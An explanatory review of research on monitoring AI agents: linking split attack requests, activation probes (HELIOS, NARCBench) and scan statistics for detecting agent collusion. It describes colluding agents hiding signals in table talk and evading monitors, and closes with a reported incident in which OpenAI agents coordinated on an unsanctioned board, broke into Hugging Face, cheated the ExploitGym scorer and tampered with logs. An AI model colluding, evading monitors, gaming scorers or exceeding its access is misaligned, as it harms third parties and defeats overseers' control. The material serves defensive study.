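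The false-block rate falls if the benign requests recur in recognisable groups and the attacker's don't. For example, the honest requests for an operation might all come from one long-standing company account. The service can then allow familiar groups and block the first request for that operation from any new one. This stopped every attack with a false-block rate of 0.8%. If honest users also arrive through new accounts that the service can't recognise, the rate returns to 17.5%. With random groupings between these extremes and a 1% limit on false blocks, the median attack success rate was 80%.

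### Retries and the tests of real defences

An attacker can respond to a block by rewording the request and sending it from a new account. Even in the favourable case with one long-standing group, this raises the attack success rate at the 1% limit from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Much of the increase comes from how the service counts false blocks. Honest users retry too, so repeatedly blocking the same operation adds to the count. If the service counts only honest users who never get through, the number of retries doesn't affect the trade-off.

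The attacker also learns from retries what works. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm that observed only whether each request passed raised the attacker's success rate from 47% to 99%. The defender learns nothing comparable, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including doing nothing. They allowed false blocks on at most 1% of benign requests for the same operations and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test set, 97.6% of attacks still succeeded under the best policy within both limits, counting one attempt at each part. A version of the clustering monitor blocked nothing at the threshold they had set in advance.

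Another policy shows the most extreme effects of the two linking errors. It used an exact list of what each request provides and a running record of the parts already released. When all users shared one record, the policy stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the benign requests. Keeping a separate record for each linkable group avoided blocking any benign requests, but the policy then stopped none of the attacks that used a new identity for each request.

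These results look much worse than those of Brown and colleagues mainly because the test was harder. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary coding and web conversations, so their monitor could do better by recognising hacking-related work. Sun and colleagues compared each attack request with benign requests for exactly the same thing. A real service probably faces a mixture of the two, depending on how many honest users want what the attacker wants. On a set of unfamiliar tasks, when Sun and colleagues reduced the benign requests to one per attack request, one policy within the limits lowered the attack success rate to 40%, but the rate rose back to 84% when the attacker had five attempts.

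The comparison also relies on synthetic requests, and the researchers swapped the requests' roles so that wording couldn't identify the attacker. They had to remove a 162-character opening shared by the benign requests because it had made several policies look better than they were. Public records don't show how often real users pool answers, so the percentages don't predict success against a live service. But the result does show that measures such as reliable identities, a price on new accounts, or limits on what people can do with the answers would help.

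### What activations could add to linking

The clustering monitor uses embeddings from a separate model that reads the text. A provider could instead compare the activations of the model that answers the requests, which might make linking harder to evade. Attackers fooled the monitor's embeddings by changing names and vocabulary, but the answering model has to do the task, so it may represent what the task accomplishes in much the same way whatever the names are. None of the studies discussed here tested activation similarity as a way to link requests.

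The closest evidence comes from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, who mapped activations in Llama-3-8B. Jailbreak prompts lay near the harmful questions that other models refuse, but the parts of split questions lay mostly near questions that models readily answer. Splitting a question into more parts made the parts look more benign. This suggests that a probe for harm would struggle to flag them individually. The map doesn't show whether two parts of one task lie closer to each other than to similar requests from other users, which is what matters for linking them.

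Even a positive answer would have limits. Sun and colleagues prove that no signal a service computes from the requests alone, including activations, can reveal who pools the answers. In the payroll example, similar activations could show that two requests concern the same team, but not whether one employee or two managers sent them. False links would also be a problem. If a service compared every pair among a million requests, an error rate of one in a million pairs would produce about 500,000 false links.

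A useful experiment would compare pairs of requests from the same task with pairs from unrelated users who want the same things. Researchers would reword the requests, then measure whether comparing activations finds more true links than comparing text embeddings, at the same rate of false links. If it does, a provider would have to store the activations, or a compressed form of them, to use this method.

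### Attackers who use several providers

Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker may use different models for different subtasks, not just different accounts. If the models belong to different companies, each company has only its own share of the requests, so even one that links them perfectly can't reconstruct the whole task. The companies couldn't directly compare activations, since each model represents text with different numbers. They would have to compare the text itself or agree on a common embedding model.

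The attacker can also do part of the work on a model that nobody monitors. Cisco Talos describes a case in which a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The logs came from several companies' tools, but this doesn't show that anyone split a single task among them.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers used mostly closed models. The companies that run such models can monitor the part of an attack that uses their own models, and the part that needs the strongest model may be the most useful to stop. But to reconstruct the whole plan, an investigator may need evidence from the attacker's own computer, which Talos obtained only because the attackers had been careless. Investigators can also check the target's system logs, where the steps of an attack appear together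 regardless of which company's model produced them.

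## Detecting collusion from several models' activations

An operator that runs a whole group of agents already knows which instances belong together, but it still needs to find out whether some of them are secretly colluding. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) score each agent's activations with a probe and combine the scores into one value for the group. They test this method, called HELIOS, on NARCBench, a benchmark of simulated groups in which two agents sometimes collude.

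In one type of NARCBench scenario, four stock analysts advise an investment committee, and two of them secretly want it to buy shares in a particular company. One praises that company and the other raises doubts about its rivals. Either analysis would be reasonable alone, but together they bias the recommendation.

### From a conversation to an alarm

HELIOS works in five steps:

1. The agents talk. In the basic set-up, four agents discuss a decision for three public rounds and then vote. Any colluders first agree on a plan in a private channel that the monitor doesn't read.
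2. The monitor records each agent's activations at the last token of its public message, in the middle layers of the model (layers 26 to 30 of 64 for Qwen3-32B).
3. A linear probe turns each agent's activations into a score.
4. An aggregation rule turns the agents' scores or activations into one value for the group.
5. The monitor raises an alarm if this value passes a threshold.

The score of agent j is

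sⱼ = zⱼ · d

where zⱼ is the agent's list of activations, rescaled so that each entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and d is the direction that best separates colluders from honest agents. To find d, the researchers compared colluders with honest agents from the same groups. They kept only runs in which both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of 50.

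A probe can easily learn a shortcut from such data. To guard against this, the researchers gave some honest agents an aggressive manner, so that the probe couldn't equate forceful language with collusion, and described the private channel differently in each scenario, from an encrypted chat to a talk in a stairwell. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance. However, the colluders' contexts still contained their secret instruction, so the collusion probe could respond to the instruction itself.

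### An unknown subgroup

The monitor has to decide whether no agents are colluding or some set of at least two is. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible sets of colluders, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight. Statisticians call the hypothesis of collusion composite because it covers many possibilities.

If the defender knew which agents to suspect and exactly how collusion changes the scores, the best test would set a threshold on the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and collusion raises the colluding agents' scores by a fixed amount. The best test then adds up the suspects' scores, so the best test for agents A and B is different from the best test for C and D. Under these assumptions, no single test is best for every possible group.

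Real scores are messier. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in the general case and think it unlikely that one exists, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly it shows. They describe two standard compromises. If p_G(x) is the likelihood of the scores x when group G colludes, and p₀(x) their likelihood when nobody does, the monitor can use

- the maximum of p_G(x)/p₀(x) over all groups G (the generalised likelihood ratio)
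- the weighted average of p_G(x)/p₀(x) over all groups G (the average likelihood ratio)

Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, compared the maximum and the average on the related problem of finding a raised stretch of unknown length in a noisy sequence. The maximum was optimal only for the shortest stretches and could lose considerable power on longer ones. The average was optimal for all but the shortest, where it was only slightly worse. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) gives conditions under which no test can tell a partly raised set of scores from pure noise with a small risk of error, and finds that whether detection is possible depends heavily on which groups of scores could be raised.

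### Five ways to combine the scores

Peak Suspicion uses the highest score in the group:

S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

Deception Split is designed for two colluders among four agents. It sorts the scores from highest, s₍₁₎, to lowest, s₍₄₎, and compares the top half with the bottom half:

S = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎)/2 − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2

Suppose four agents have scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.7 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion is 2.1, and Deception Split is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. Now suppose an honest group discusses a bribery case, and the subject raises all the agents' scores, to 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. Peak Suspicion rises to 2.4, so any threshold that flags the first group also flags the honest one. Deception Split falls to 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, because subtracting the average of the lower half from the average of the upper half cancels any increase the agents share.

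Rose and colleagues prove that both rules are generalised likelihood-ratio tests under simplified assumptions, including that scores are independent and normally distributed. The proof for Peak Suspicion also assumes that the defender knows the normal level of an honest agent's score and that a single colluder stands out. The proof for Deception Split assumes that the defender knows how many agents collude, but not the normal level.

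The subtraction has a drawback. The table gives the exact share of groups that each rule flags when honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and both thresholds allow a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Group of four | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two colluders, each 3 higher than normal | 82% | 53% |
| Two colluders, but only one 3 higher than normal | 58% | 21% |
| Honest group, everyone 1.5 higher than normal | 33% | 1% |

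If the normal level is stable, Peak Suspicion catches far more collusion, but if that level varies from one discussion to the next, it flags a third of the harmless groups in the last row. Agents in a group all read the same discussion, so some shared variation is likely, but its size depends on the task.

Activation Alignment doesn't use the probe's scores. It measures how closely the agents' full lists of activations point in the same direction, averaged over all pairs:

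S = average of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i < j

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|) is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. The idea is that an agent that encodes or decodes a hidden message processes the same text differently from the others, even if its score is normal.

The other two rules are classifiers trained on whole runs with and without collusion. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and joins their activations end to end. For four copies of Qwen3-32B, this gives 20,480 numbers, which the method compresses to 50 before classifying the run. The Asymmetry Probe uses only the variance, range, mean and Deception Split value of the scores.

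### The three tiers of NARCBench

The researchers train every probe on the first tier, called Core, and use the other two to test whether detection carries over to new situations.

Core has 50 committee scenarios in 17 domains, such as law, medicine and the military. Each runs once with two colluders and once without, giving 100 runs. In one scenario, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. The clinical evidence slightly favours the first patient, but two members have private instructions to push for the second because a major donor wants it. For results on Core itself, the researchers train on 16 domains and test on the remaining one.

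Transfer has 72 runs, from six types of task with six scenarios each, again with and without collusion. Besides the stock analysts, the tasks involve reviewing code, building and releasing software, writing a knowledge base, producing a research report and covering a news story. In the software task, one colluder writes code with a hidden flaw and the other writes tests that avoid the flawed part. Honest agents often notice, but the benchmark counts failed attempts as collusion too. The researchers checked Qwen3-32B's 36 collusion runs by hand and kept 30. They dropped four because a colluder ignored the instruction and two because the planted code never reached the public stage.

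Stego has 40 runs of a blackjack game, 20 of them with collusion. One colluder tracks whether the remaining cards favour the players and signals this to a partner, who bets accordingly. The signals have to look like ordinary table talk. The pair invents a new code before each game. In one code, a question means the partner should sit out, a plain remark means a bet of $50, and an enthusiastic remark means $250. The partner's bets usually followed the cards, with an average correlation of 0.42, against about zero for the other players. The code failed completely in a few games, but the researchers kept them because the agents had still tried to collude.

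### Results by model and rule

Rose and colleagues tested four open models, each with a probe trained on its own activations. On the Core tier, every rule except Activation Alignment had an AUROC of 1.00 on all four models. Activation Alignment's AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The table shows the AUROC on the other two tiers, with Transfer first and Stego second.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
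|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

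The best rule for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game, which looks nothing like the committee debates in the training data. But an operator has to pick a rule in advance, and the Core results are little help in choosing one. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment was the worst of the five rules on Core and the only one that worked well on the card game. The Asymmetry Probe had a perfect score on Core but an AUROC of 0.65 on the card game.

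The Transfer results also vary widely between tasks. On Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 1.00 for code review but 0.32 for the software-release task, where honest groups usually scored higher than colluding ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, its AUROC was 0.12 for research reports. Each of these figures comes from at most six collusion runs and six honest ones, so a few unusual runs can change them a lot. For GPT-OSS-20B, three of the six tasks produced no usable collusion, because the model refused or the attempt failed the researchers' checks.

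Detection was generally best on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, and worst on GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest. Rose and colleagues suggest that more capable models may stick to the collusive task more consistently and so leave a clearer signal. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only four models, which differ in many ways besides size.

AUROC makes these monitors look more useful than they would be at a low false-alarm rate. On Llama's Transfer runs, the best rule caught 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is rough because there are only 36 honest runs, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.8%. On the card game, Activation Alignment perfectly separated Llama's 20 collusion runs from its 20 honest ones, but with so few honest runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

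Rose and colleagues calculate a separate AUROC for each Transfer task and average them, so they never compare a colluding code review with an honest news report. An operator who wants one threshold for all tasks has to make that comparison. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled the tasks in the benchmark's released data, the best rule had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, depending on the model, and a recall of 17% to 23% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

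### Text judges on the card game

The researchers also asked language models to judge the card games from the public table talk alone. The table shows how many of the 20 collusion runs each judge flagged, followed by how many of the 20 honest runs.

| What the judge received | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to watch for anything suspicious | 1 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 3 / 0 | 19 / 9 |
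| The description plus examples of card counting | 2 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Examples from the committee tier | 1 / 0 | 11 / 0 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because Claude's examples there also came from committee runs. It caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs with those examples, but made no mistakes when given examples of card counting. The public conversation therefore contains enough evidence for a strong reader who knows what to look for. The probes' advantage is that nobody had to anticipate the card game to train them.

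The judges saw only the table talk, whereas a colluder's activations also depend on its private instructions. Another natural baseline would be a program that compares each player's bets with the cards. But a game has only eight hands, so an honest player's bets can follow the cards by chance.

### Scan statistics

Deception Split assumes that there are two colluders. A scan statistic drops this assumption by scoring every possible group and taking the highest score. Statisticians first used it to find periods with unusually many events. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) explains that the original version used a window of fixed width, and that maximising the likelihood ratio over every position and width gives the version for an unknown width.

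Mohsin and Rahman adapted two scan statistics to probe scores. The one they call CA-T compares the average score in a suspected group C with the average of the remaining agents R:

S(C) = (mean of C − mean of R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|)

Here |C| and |R| are the numbers of agents in each group. The division accounts for averages over fewer agents varying more. The monitor uses the largest value of S and reports the group that produced it. For any group size, the agents with the highest scores give the largest S, so the monitor can sort the agents by score and check one group per size. With eight agents, this means checking seven groups instead of 254.

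Suppose six agents have scores of 2.1, 1.9, 1.7, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2.

| Suspects | Difference between averages | S |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Top 2 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| Top 3 | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Top 4 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| Top 5 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

The maximum is at three suspects, so the monitor flags the first three agents. A rule that always flags two agents would treat the third as honest. Rose and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in an appendix to extend Deception Split to an unknown number of colluders, but they did not test it.

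The second statistic, CA-GLR, computes a log-likelihood ratio for each agent, which measures how much more its score resembles a colluder's than an honest agent's. The monitor adds up the positive ratios and flags those agents. If colluders' scores average 3, honest scores average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio for a score of x is 3x − 4.5. The first three agents in the example then contribute 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, for a total of 3.6, and the others contribute nothing. Like Peak Suspicion, CA-GLR depends on a stable normal level, whereas CA-T cancels any shift that all the agents share.

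Searching more groups creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) points out that the scan performs worse relative to the average likelihood ratio as the share of raised scores grows, and that varying the threshold with group size can restore its performance. These results are for large numbers of observations in which the raised ones have a structure, so they may not apply to a handful of agents.

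Mohsin and Rahman tested the rules on committees of three to eight agents with one to seven colluders, using the strongest probe they had trained. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Peak Suspicion caught 86% of the collusion attempts, CA-GLR 85% and CA-T 76%. Peak Suspicion, the simplest rule, was thus as good as a scan at detecting that collusion was happening. A lone colluder was the hardest to catch. Among groups of two or more colluders, CA-T did worst with seven, probably because only one honest agent was left for comparison. If each colluder's score is 3 higher than normal, the expected value of S for the true group is 4.2 with four colluders among eight agents but only 2.8 with seven.

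The scans were much better at naming the colluders than the text classifier or the language-model judges. Peak Suspicion can name only its top suspect. Mohsin and Rahman measured accuracy with the Jaccard overlap, the number of correctly named colluders divided by the number of agents who were named, colluding, or both. CA-T scored 1.00 and CA-GLR 0.92, compared with 0.56 for a classifier that reads the text and 0.29 for the best language-model judge. An operator who knows which agents to suspect can suspend them instead of the whole group.

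### Groups of different models

The rules described so far assume that every agent runs the same model, but a company might have Llama write its code and Qwen review it. One probe can't work on both, because each model learns its own way of representing text. Qwen3-32B uses 5,120 numbers per token and GPT-OSS-20B uses 2,880, so a direction learned on one has the wrong length for the other. Two models that used the same number per token would still use those numbers differently.

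Each model therefore needs its own probe, and the scores then need a common scale. Suppose honest agents average 0 on Llama's probe, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 on Qwen's, with a standard deviation of 4. A Llama agent with a score of 3 is highly unusual, while a Qwen agent with a score of 7 is ordinary, yet Peak Suspicion would pick the Qwen agent. The operator can correct this by subtracting each model's honest average and dividing by its standard deviation:

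z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

The Llama agent then scores 3 and the Qwen agent 0.5. This puts honest agents' scores on the same scale, but collusion may still raise one model's scores more than another's. CA-GLR could allow for that by estimating the colluders' scores separately for each model.

Activation Alignment has no such fix, because the angle between two different models' activations has no clear meaning. The monitor could compare only agents that share a model. Sorted Concatenation would also fail, because the same position in its combined list could hold Llama's numbers in one run and Qwen's in the next.

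*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead averages activations from harmless runs and scores each agent by how far its activations are from that average. This method also needs a separate average and threshold for each model. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman tested groups that mix different base models, so it is unclear how much accuracy a combined monitor would lose.

A monitor's threshold may need recalibrating when the task changes, even if the model stays the same. Mohsin and Rahman trained a monitor on committee discussions and used it unchanged on code reviews. It ranked the runs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. When they trained on code reviews and tested on committee discussions, the rate was 4.0%. Resetting the threshold requires only honest runs of the new task, which are easier to collect than examples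 of collusion.

### What the design depends on

HELIOS needs the activations of every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues tested it on open-weight models, whose activations anyone can read, and point out that a company serving a closed model could run it internally. A customer using that model through an API could not. If agents from several companies negotiate with each other, perhaps no single company can read all of their activations. Detection is less effective when some activations are missing. In the earlier example, where two colluders' scores are 3 higher than normal, Peak Suspicion catches 82% of such groups when it reads all four agents' activations but 62% when it can't read one colluder's.

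The main results also come from groups of four with exactly two colluders, while real systems can have hundreds of agents. With eight copies of Qwen3-32B, every rule still worked almost perfectly on the card game, but detection on the Transfer tasks was much worse. With two colluders among the eight, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 0.51 and Deception Split 0.58, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 in groups of four. Sorted Concatenation did best, with 0.64, and reached 0.74 when four of the eight colluded.

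In all these runs, the colluding models followed an instruction to collude, and the researchers knew which models had received it. Collusion that develops without an instruction may leave different traces. A single verdict per run also gives no early warning, although Rose and colleagues describe how sequential tests could provide one.

Agents may also behave differently if they know about the monitor. When Rose and colleagues told Qwen3-32B agents that they were under evaluation, the agents still colluded, and the average AUROC of Deception Split on the two new tiers fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Mohsin and Rahman found a larger effect at a fixed threshold. Recall with CA-GLR fell from 87% to 71% when they warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and activations, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Most of the loss came from a drop in all the agents'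 scores, so a new threshold recovered much of it. None of these agents had been trained against the monitor, which would be a harder test.

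## Coordination that nobody instructed

The colluders in NARCBench all had a private instruction to collude. Groups of instances can also cause harm without being instructed to. They may talk to each other and settle on a plan, make the same choice without talking, or each take small, permitted actions that are harmful in total. In some of these cases no instance represents the outcome as harm, so a probe trained on instructed colluders may have nothing to detect.

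### Planning, converging and adding up

Rose and colleagues define collusion as harmful action by at least two agents that have communicated with each other. Communication includes messages passed on by other agents and watching what another agent did earlier. Coordination is broader, because agents can coordinate without communicating and without making anyone worse off.

The operator or the people affected decide what counts as harmful. An earlier definition (Foxabbott et al., 2023) requires the colluders to benefit at a victim's expense. To apply it, an investigator has to know what each agent gains, and it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences.

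Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the communication caused the harmful action. They dropped this condition because testing it means rerunning the agents with messages removed, which isn't always possible. An operator who can do this can check whether the agents would have converged on the same choices without the messages.

When agents form a plan by talking, the plan is in the participants' contexts, so their activations can reflect it. Agents that share weights can also converge without communicating. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble, and 50,000 customers each ask a separate instance whether to move their savings. Every instance cautiously advises moving the money until the facts are clear. This advice is defensible for each customer, but if they all follow it, they cause a bank run.

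A monitor that looks for an unusual agent finds none here, because the instances' activations are probably much alike. Deception Split and CA-T subtract whatever the agents have in common, so in this case they remove the whole signal. But the tendency is in the weights, so the developer can find it before release by asking one instance the question and considering what happens if everyone gets the same answer.

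Incentives can also make agents converge. Fish and colleagues (2024), whose work Rose and colleagues cite, found that language models settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. If each agent learns that its rival matches every price cut, neither gains by cutting. This may still count as collusion under the definition above, since each agent watches the other's past prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), which Rose and colleagues also cite, found that a stated prohibition alone did not prevent collusion among agents under pressure to optimise.

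Separate actions can add up to harm even without a shared tendency. With the waived late fees, only a running total would reveal the harm.

### What probes for instructed collusion detect

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether collusion probes respond to an agent's decision or only to its instructions. They gave some agents the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had declined, and these agents refused in the private channel. Rose and colleagues' probe did not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). AcMAS, another published detector, flags agents whose activations are far from normal. A rebuilt version of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

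A stronger probe, trained with refusers among its harmless examples, separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers then removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61, and to between 0.75 and 0.80 on a code-review task and with two other models. The shortened contexts were unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the drop, but the instruction clearly accounted for much of the probe's original success.

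Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction but told them they could choose whether to follow it, to get closer to an unforced decision. By a loose standard, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it. With stricter labels for joining, the probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in new scenarios. It had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers once the instruction was no longer in their contexts. When used as a monitor, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more examples of joiners did not help.

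In another test, the researchers gave every agent an honest prompt but trained a collusive goal into the weights of some, using replies from earlier colluders. The stronger probe identified the altered agents with an AUROC of 0.995. However, at the threshold set on instructed agents, it flagged 21% to 28% of the harmless runs along with all the collusive ones. The probe trained on free choices flagged no harmless runs, but it caught only 14% of the collusive ones.

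This is good evidence that activations can reveal a collusive goal that isn't in any prompt. But the goal came from copying instructed colluders, so it may resemble an instructed goal more than one that agents develop on their own. The probe might also be detecting some other trace that the colluders' replies left in the weights, instead of a collusive goal.

Mohsin and Rahman tentatively conclude that their probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. An intervention supports this. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. If they are right, the probes should do worst on agents that contribute to a harm without holding such a goal.

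### Transfer to emergent collusion

*Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds and may start to collude without being told to. A faulty character count prevents them from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway.

Rose and colleagues recreated this environment, which they call Verdict, with Qwen3 agents. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 then read the agents' justifications for their verdicts and their later reflections, and found collusive reasoning in only two of those 229 rounds.

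The team applied its probes without retraining them. It also tried them in a second environment, a much simplified version of the OpenAI incident described below. In this environment, agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution. The table shows the AUROC of each rule.

| Rule | Verdict | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 | 0.71 |
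| Deception Split | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On Verdict, the three rules that use only the probe's scores did no better than chance. The two that did better use the agents' full activations. The direction that separates instructed colluders from honest agents was therefore little use here, although the activations did differ between the two kinds of round. That difference may come from something other than collusion. For example, Sorted Concatenation might respond to how much the agents disagreed.

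Even the best result would make a weak alarm. If the scores for both kinds of round were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.73 would mean a recall of about 7% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Deception Split was also at a disadvantage because when both agents in a pair collude, there is no honest agent to compare them with.

The labels are also a problem, because a round counted as collusive if just one agent colluded, although the formal definition requires at least two. Rose and colleagues also say they don't yet know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. An agent that approves work out of carelessness has no collusive goal for a probe to find. Better labels could therefore make the probes look better or worse.

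The message-board results are even less certain. In 1,152 runs with four gpt-oss-120b agents each, at least two agents read the request in only 153, and only four agents posted a solution. With four positive cases, a random detector could easily have an AUROC anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers also used a probe from a different model, Qwen3-32B, and simply cut the longer list of activations to the shorter length.

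Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe, without retraining it, on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. The probe had an AUROC of 0.50. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents talked openly about colluding in their channel.

Differences between the two studies may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that only two of 229 collusive rounds mentioned collusion. The studies used the same kind of environment but different conversations, and they looked for collusion in different places. Shi and colleagues' agents discussed it in their messages to each other, whereas Claude judged the justifications and reflections that accompanied the verdicts. An agent can propose a deal to its partner and then give a neutral reason for approving the partner's work, so a monitor that reads only official explanations could miss an agreement that is obvious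 in the messages.

The activations may have contained signs of the collusion even though the probe's AUROC was 0.50, because a model that writes an open proposal to collude must compute something related to it. The probe had learned from agents with a secret instruction and evidently did not respond to this different situation. This is a reason to monitor the text as well, since a simple check of the text may catch open collusion that a sophisticated probe misses.

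### Synergy between agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses information theory to test whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. The test measures how much the agents' present behaviour tells an observer about what happens next, and splits this information into parts. For two agents X and Y and a later outcome Z,

I(X, Y; Z) = redundancy + unique(X) + unique(Y) + synergy

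Redundancy is information an observer can get from either agent alone. The unique terms are information available from only one of them, and synergy is information available only from both together. In the exclusive-or example, the whole bit is synergy. If two instances always make the same choice and that choice determines the outcome, the whole bit is redundancy.

This helps separate two explanations for coordinated behaviour. Instances that give the same answer because they share weights mainly produce redundancy, as in the bank example. Instances that adjust to each other, with one doing what the other leaves undone, can produce synergy.

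Riedl tested this with a guessing game. Each agent picks a number without talking to the others, and the group learns only whether the total is too high or too low. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, they began to complement each other in pursuing the shared target. The control groups showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents.

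Synergy doesn't show that a group is doing harm, because any good team has it. It also takes a lot of data to estimate. If each agent's behaviour and the outcome can take ten values, a single pair of agents has 1,000 possible combinations, and most need to occur several times for a reliable estimate. An operator might collect enough data from a trading system that runs all day, but not from a one-off attack.

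Riedl measured synergy in the agents' guesses, not their activations. A monitor could in principle apply the same test to activations, but it would have to compress them first, since one agent's activations may contain thousands of numbers per token. Compressing them to a single harm score per agent would not be enough, because in the exclusive-or example such scores lose all the synergy.

### Regret

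*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by what it costs the group. Regret is the gap between the best result the agents could have achieved together and the result they did achieve:

regret = best possible joint reward − actual joint reward

Suppose four agents divide 100 hours of laboratory time between research projects. The best schedule finishes 20 projects, but theirs finishes 14, so their regret, the shortfall from the best schedule, is 6 projects. Two of the agents may have favoured each other's projects, with a plausible reason for every hour. A monitor that judges each request separately might find nothing wrong, but the regret still includes the lost projects.

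Poor planning also causes regret, so a high value does not prove collusion. The operator could rerun the task while preventing the two suspects from communicating. If the regret then falls to 1, their communication probably caused most of the loss. This is close to the causal test that Rose and colleagues would like to use, and it also requires being able to rerun the agents.

Regret works best when the operator can calculate the ideal result. The operator may be able to do this for a laboratory schedule, but usually can't for a long software project. The reward also has to account for harm to everyone the agents might affect. If the agents raise their score by damaging another company's systems, regret based on the score alone will make the damage look like success.

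Rose and colleagues note that Colosseum and similar audits use agents' outputs or behaviour rather than the models' internals. Regret can't be calculated from activations alone, because it depends on what happens in the world. But once auditors see from the regret that a group is losing value, probing the agents' activations might help them find out which agents are responsible and whether they share a goal.

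### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said that an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and that the agents' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

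*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands. The agents had no instruction to attack the company, but they communicated extensively and the result was harmful, so this was collusion in the sense defined above.

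The agents were apparently focused mainly on the evaluation itself, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the exercises, according to Greenblatt's summary of the independent investigation (2026). They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, the reconstructed motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked. A probe for an intention to hurt Hugging Face might therefore have detected little, even in agents that knew they were breaking in.

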